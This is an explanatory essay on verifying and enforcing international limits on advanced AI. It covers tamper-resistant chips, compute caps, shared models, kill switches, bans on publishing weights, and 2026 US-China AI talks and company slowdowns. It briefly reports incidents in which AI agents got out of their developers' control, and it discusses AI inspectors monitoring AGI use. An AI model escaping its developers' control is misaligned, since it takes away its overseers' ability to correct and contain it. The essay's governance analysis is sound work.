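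The processor could also enforce rules. It might block a large training job that lacked permission, or disable the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months.

Rival governments would have to trust the device, even though one of them might have built a back door into it. The design would therefore be public. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. Aarne and Petrie also suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If 1,000 devices were bad, about as many as the month-long run in the example needs, testing one in a thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testing three in a thousand would raise the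 chance to 95 per cent.

In April 2025, building verification into AI chips was still a proposal. Some chips could already encrypt their work and prove a few things about it, but not for jobs that used several chips at once. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, though early ones might be less secure and enforce only simple rules. That November, MIRI's researchers knew of no significant recent progress. They expected that developing chips that could resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years, and that refitting existing chips would take perhaps another one or two. Until then, inspectors would have to be present at the data centres, or the chips would have to stay off.

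### Keeping the balance of power

Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to assure a state that its rival's AI won't leave it helpless. The simplest is to cap the computing used to train each model, which the new chips could verify. A cap on each country's total AI computing wouldn't need the new chips, because tracking chip sales would be enough. Neither cap stops algorithms from improving, though, and a country with more chips overall could use more AIs to improve its algorithms. Capping what the models can do would be more direct, but it relies on tests that a developer can't cheat.

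Sharing looks more promising. The leader could install its best model on the follower's sealed chips, where the follower could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Even if the leader later broke its other promises, it couldn't take the model back. But the shared model would soon be out of date, so the leader would have to keep sharing new ones.

A leader would probably prefer to promise only that it won't threaten anyone's independence, for example by agreeing not to build defences that would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. This promise would let it keep the economic benefits of its lead, but would be very hard to check, because an AGI might invent a way to disarm a rival that nobody had thought to ban. Followers would do better to insist on shared models or caps while they still have the power to bargain.

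If chips enforced the rules automatically, a state that found a flaw could free its own chips and race ahead while everyone else's stayed restricted. It might even be able to veto the update that would fix the flaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies behaviour would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected a violation.

### Between a limit and a halt

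Some proposals would regulate what AI projects do without setting how many there can be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would forbid members from using the most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. The agreement would start with a unique ID for each chip and a register of sales, and add controls on the chips themselves later. This could suit governments that aren't ready to decide between a limit and a halt, but they would have to agree on what counts as excessively risky.

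The United States and China could also merge their frontier work into one international project. Inspectors would then have only one project above the ceiling to check, with staff from both countries inside it, and neither country would have to wonder what the other's AGI could do. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political ask. If the shared AGI followed orders, the two governments would have to agree on them, and perhaps on what it should do when they disagreed. A quarrel could end the project quickly, because both countries would have people who knew how to build another AGI.

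A looser version leaves the projects separate but puts their computing under joint control. Each chip could need a regular licence from both governments, or each government could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips. Another option, raised with the draft agreement, is to move key data centres to third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew. A switch would give the follower real influence over the leader. It would also make starting a war more tempting, since whoever used it first could shut down the enemy's AGI without killing anyone. The danger would be smaller if using the switch shut down both sides' chips.

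Any of these arrangements would need a ban on publishing the weights of an AGI, as Herd's correspondent insisted. Nobody needs inspectors to notice that a company has published a model's weights, but by then it is too late to do much about it. For this reason, the draft agreement would only prevent people from training older models above its ceiling much further. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these models, many of them with published weights.

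For AGI, the ban would have to prevent the weights from being published in the first place. Sealed chips could help by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could run them. A thief would then need to break into a chip, though breaking into one might be enough. A government that wanted to help an ally could also leak the weights and blame hackers, so the other members would want to inspect its security as well as its chips.

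### Fewer chips every year

Both a moratorium and a limit get harder to enforce as training takes less computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that 1,000 chips can train in a month today will need about 111 chips in two years and 12 in four, few enough that the draft agreement lets people keep them without monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which at that rate is nearly two years' worth of progress at once.

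This is why their treaty restricts research. They think states would probably notice a large secret research programme, but admit that a few people with ordinary computers might escape attention while working on an entirely different kind of AI. A research ban could still slow progress a good deal, because most researchers want to publish, get paid and stay out of prison.

Training methods that need fewer chips would be a bigger problem for a limit than for a halt, because the limit's members would continue the research. Their AGIs might discover how to build an AGI with a few dozen chips, and one leak would let others do it. Keeping such a discovery secret would also make the members suspicious of each other, since inspectors can't compare projects whose methods they aren't allowed to see. A limit meant to last would probably need its own restrictions on research into training with less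 computing power.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about cheaper training. Like Pilz and colleagues, they expect those with the most chips to stay ahead and use their stronger models for defence, so they think an agreement needs to govern only the frontier as it advances. This argument suits a limit better than a moratorium, which is meant to stop the frontier from advancing, and it holds only where defence can keep up.

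### Who does the watching

If newcomers eventually need only a few chips, inspectors will have to watch people as well as data centres. Herd's idea of universal surveillance by cooperating AGIs would make that possible, because AGIs could read far more than human inspectors. The sealed chips might make this surveillance less intrusive. Two governments could agree on an AI inspector that ran inside the chips, checked how people used an AGI, and reported only violations.

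Such a system would still make mistakes. If a billion people each made ten requests a day and the inspector wrongly flagged one in a million, it would expose 10,000 innocent requests every day. Aarne and Petrie point out that the same search for software flaws can help somebody protect a computer or break into it, so the calculation alone doesn't show the user's intent. Judging intent would require collecting more private information about who was asking and why.

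Governments could also abuse the controls. A ministry that issued licences for chips could shut down a newspaper's AI system or a political opponent's company. Aarne and Petrie would put the devices only in specialised AI chips, require several states to approve any new rule, and always allow some small-scale computing. These measures would make it harder for one government to misuse the system, but they would do less to protect people if several governments wanted to silence them.

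MIRI's researchers think their treaty carries smaller authoritarian risks than having no agreement, because without one, between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. That is a reasonable defence of a moratorium, under which the governments doing the monitoring would not have an AGI. Under a limit, those governments would have an AGI as well as the monitoring, and an AGI that followed orders could read everything they collected.

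## What governments and companies have accepted so far

The United States and China have not agreed to inspections, sealed chips or any of the other controls that a limit or a halt would need. But in 2026 they began regular talks about AI, and the US government showed that it can make an American company withdraw a model. AGI would be a harder test, but these events give some idea of which arrangement each side might accept.

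### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The governments held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

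The Washington summit produced written commitments. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same sentences on AI but calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence.

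Neither China's list nor the White House's sentences on AI include a limit on the number of AI projects, what their systems can do, chips or publishing weights. The two governments agreed only to talk and to warn each other.

The US and China have not explained how the warnings would work. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

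The channel could still help with a problem from Payne's simulated crises, where a player whose weapon went off by mistake could not prove that it was an accident. If a government explains only after the damage is done, its explanation is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is more believable, because a deliberate attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending one. The channel is most useful if each government reports its own companies' accidents while it could still hope to keep them secret.

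The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. The two countries' leaders met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology.

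Bessent then announced a more specific pledge, that people should always be involved when armed forces use AI to make decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying it first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". The narrower wording may exclude shooting down a missile or blocking a cyberattack, which may also happen too fast for a person to approve. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention a military pledge.

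If China confirms the pledge, it will go further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new pledge is aimed at machines that start wars on their own. The rival controllers in Herd's argument are people, who could order an AGI to attack without breaking the pledge.

### A threat to slow China down

Goldstein and Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's AI development, presumably by restricting trade in chips and other supplies, and to use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries.

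The threat and the offer have to go together, as an invented example shows. Suppose coming first in AI is worth 100 to China, permanent second place is worth 20, and a deal that slows both countries but leaves China a chance to catch up is worth 30. Racing is then worth 100 times China's chance of winning plus 20 times its chance of losing.

| | China's chance of winning | Value of racing | Permanent second place (20) | Mutual deal (30) |
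|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttling | 25% | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Weak throttling | 20% | 36 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strong throttling | 5% | 24 | Refuse | Accept |

China always refuses permanent second place here, because the worst it can get by racing is also second place. It might accept if it feared the race itself. If racing also carried a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe worth 0, strong throttling would reduce the value of racing to about 19. China would also accept a more generous deal, worth 50, without any threat.

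If Goldstein and Salib are right, China will never agree to halt its own projects while an American one continues, so only force could stop them. By their argument, China could accept a limit that includes it, but it would accept a moratorium only if it did not expect to still be behind when the moratorium ended.

The threat may be weaker than it looks, because China is already trying to do without what Washington could withhold. Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they may buy with a licence. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. In the example, self-sufficiency would turn strong throttling into weak throttling, and China would again refuse the mutual deal.

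Each new restriction the United States imposes also leaves it with less to threaten. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Once a restriction is in force, the United States can only offer to lift it, and that offer works only if China believes the restriction would stay lifted. China can also retaliate, since the two countries have not settled their dispute over rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need.

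However, Chinese commentators have an obvious reason to call the restrictions useless. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, and Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output supports his view. The threat will probably have real force for a few years, then lose it as China's chip industry grows. By Fearon's theory of war, the threat also gives China more reason to sabotage the leader now.

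### Controls on American companies

The US government can act much faster against domestic companies. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the online publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

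This confirms that a government does not need an AGI to restrain a company on its own territory. But the order against Anthropic stopped the company from offering the models and did not require it to destroy them. A company that built an AGI and used it only internally would release nothing, so it would have nothing to submit for approval.

The framework also does not limit the number of projects. It could do so if officials started refusing newcomers, but other countries would have trouble trusting such a system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A few days later, Bessent spoke of comparing testing methods with China.

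The strictest attempt so far to restrict who can build advanced AI is the chip policy the United States imposes on China. The policy treats China as a newcomer to keep out, although it is already the second AI power. That looks more like slowly and partially stopping the leader's main rival than like the limit Herd defended.

### What the companies and their staff want

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People could sign it even if they disagreed about when to use those tools to slow development.

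Their bosses went further in September, after several incidents in which AI agents got out of their developers' control. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also slowed his company's work and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

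In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the leading American companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

His plan limits the speed of development but not the number of projects, much like the common rule in Gan's model. American companies could lose their lead if they followed it alone for long. If each 90-day wait delayed them by its full length and Chinese developers never waited, two waits would use up most of the average American lead of seven months, and a third would put China ahead. With 60-day waits, China would move ahead after the fourth. American companies that accept this plan therefore have a strong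 interest in a deal that slows China too.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies are shaping the rules to protect themselves from competition. The charge is plausible because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and absorb a three-month delay more easily than a start-up could. But people who want only a few AGI projects want rules that keep newcomers out. For them, the problems are that the companies that would survive are helping to write the rules, and that Amodei's plan would not keep out newcomers abroad.

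None of these proposals would require a company to stop permanently so that a competitor can finish alone. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safe enough to help, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google.

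### What everyone else would want

If the United States and China ran a limit together, they would be asking every other country to give up AGI in return for a share in its benefits, much like the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If AGI added $10 trillion a year to the world's output and the two countries gave a tenth of it to the roughly 6.5 billion people who live elsewhere, each person would get about $150 a year. That would be a large sum in Malawi, but in Germany it would hardly make up for depending on foreigners for medicine, science and defence.

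Richer countries would probably want a vote on the rules and something they could keep using if the relationship soured, such as copies of the models on their own sealed chips. The September agreement mentions the benefits of AI but promises nothing to third countries.

China is already courting some of the countries that a limit would leave out. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Its foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, responded to the September agreement by insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The two countries that would have to run a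 limit therefore disagree about whether other countries should have a say in it. China may also find it awkward to tell its 28 partners that they can never have their own AGI.

The American public seems to favour more caution than either government has shown. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised that year's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

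That wording groups people who would wait for proof with people who want a permanent ban, so the 64 per cent figure doesn't measure support for a ban alone. It also doesn't mention any drawbacks, and some of these people might change their minds if told that China would continue or that a ban would delay new medicines. The survey is better evidence that American politicians could support a moratorium without much political risk than that voters would insist on one. Its sponsor also campaigns for the prohibition, and the survey came before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have made people more worried.

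### From first talks to AGI

The press has compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles in 1972. Talking came first then too, but the nine years between the hotline and the missile agreement would be a long time in AI, and many talks produce no agreement.

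The United States and China held an earlier round of talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese government treated those talks mostly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans concentrated on national security and the risks of the technology. Holding the new talks alongside trade negotiations may make it easier to exchange chips for promises about AI, but a quarrel over tariffs could then end both.

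The talks are strong evidence that the two countries would keep to a limit on AGI only if countries that wouldn't keep to one would be unlikely to hold such talks. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the two countries would keep to a limit at 20 per cent. If countries that would do so hold talks like these 90 per cent of the time, and countries that wouldn't hold them 60 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. Letting foreign inspectors into a leading laboratory would be much stronger evidence. If half of the countries that would keep to a limit would allow this, but only 5 per cent of the others, the estimate would rise from 27 to 79 per cent.

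Neither country has yet made so large a sacrifice. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." A leader who believes that has more to lose from restraint as AGI gets closer, as in the many-round model of Abraham and colleagues.

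Yet Herd expected the discussion to change once people could see a clearly human-level AGI, and the events of 2026 support him a little. In September Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and two months later he was recommending minimal ones. Only his words had changed, and he still rejected strong regulation, but this shows that a government's position can shift within weeks. What the two countries refuse today is therefore not a reliable guide to what they would refuse after a serious accident. A bad enough scare could also make them race harder, as Tan expects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least agree on what counts as an incident.
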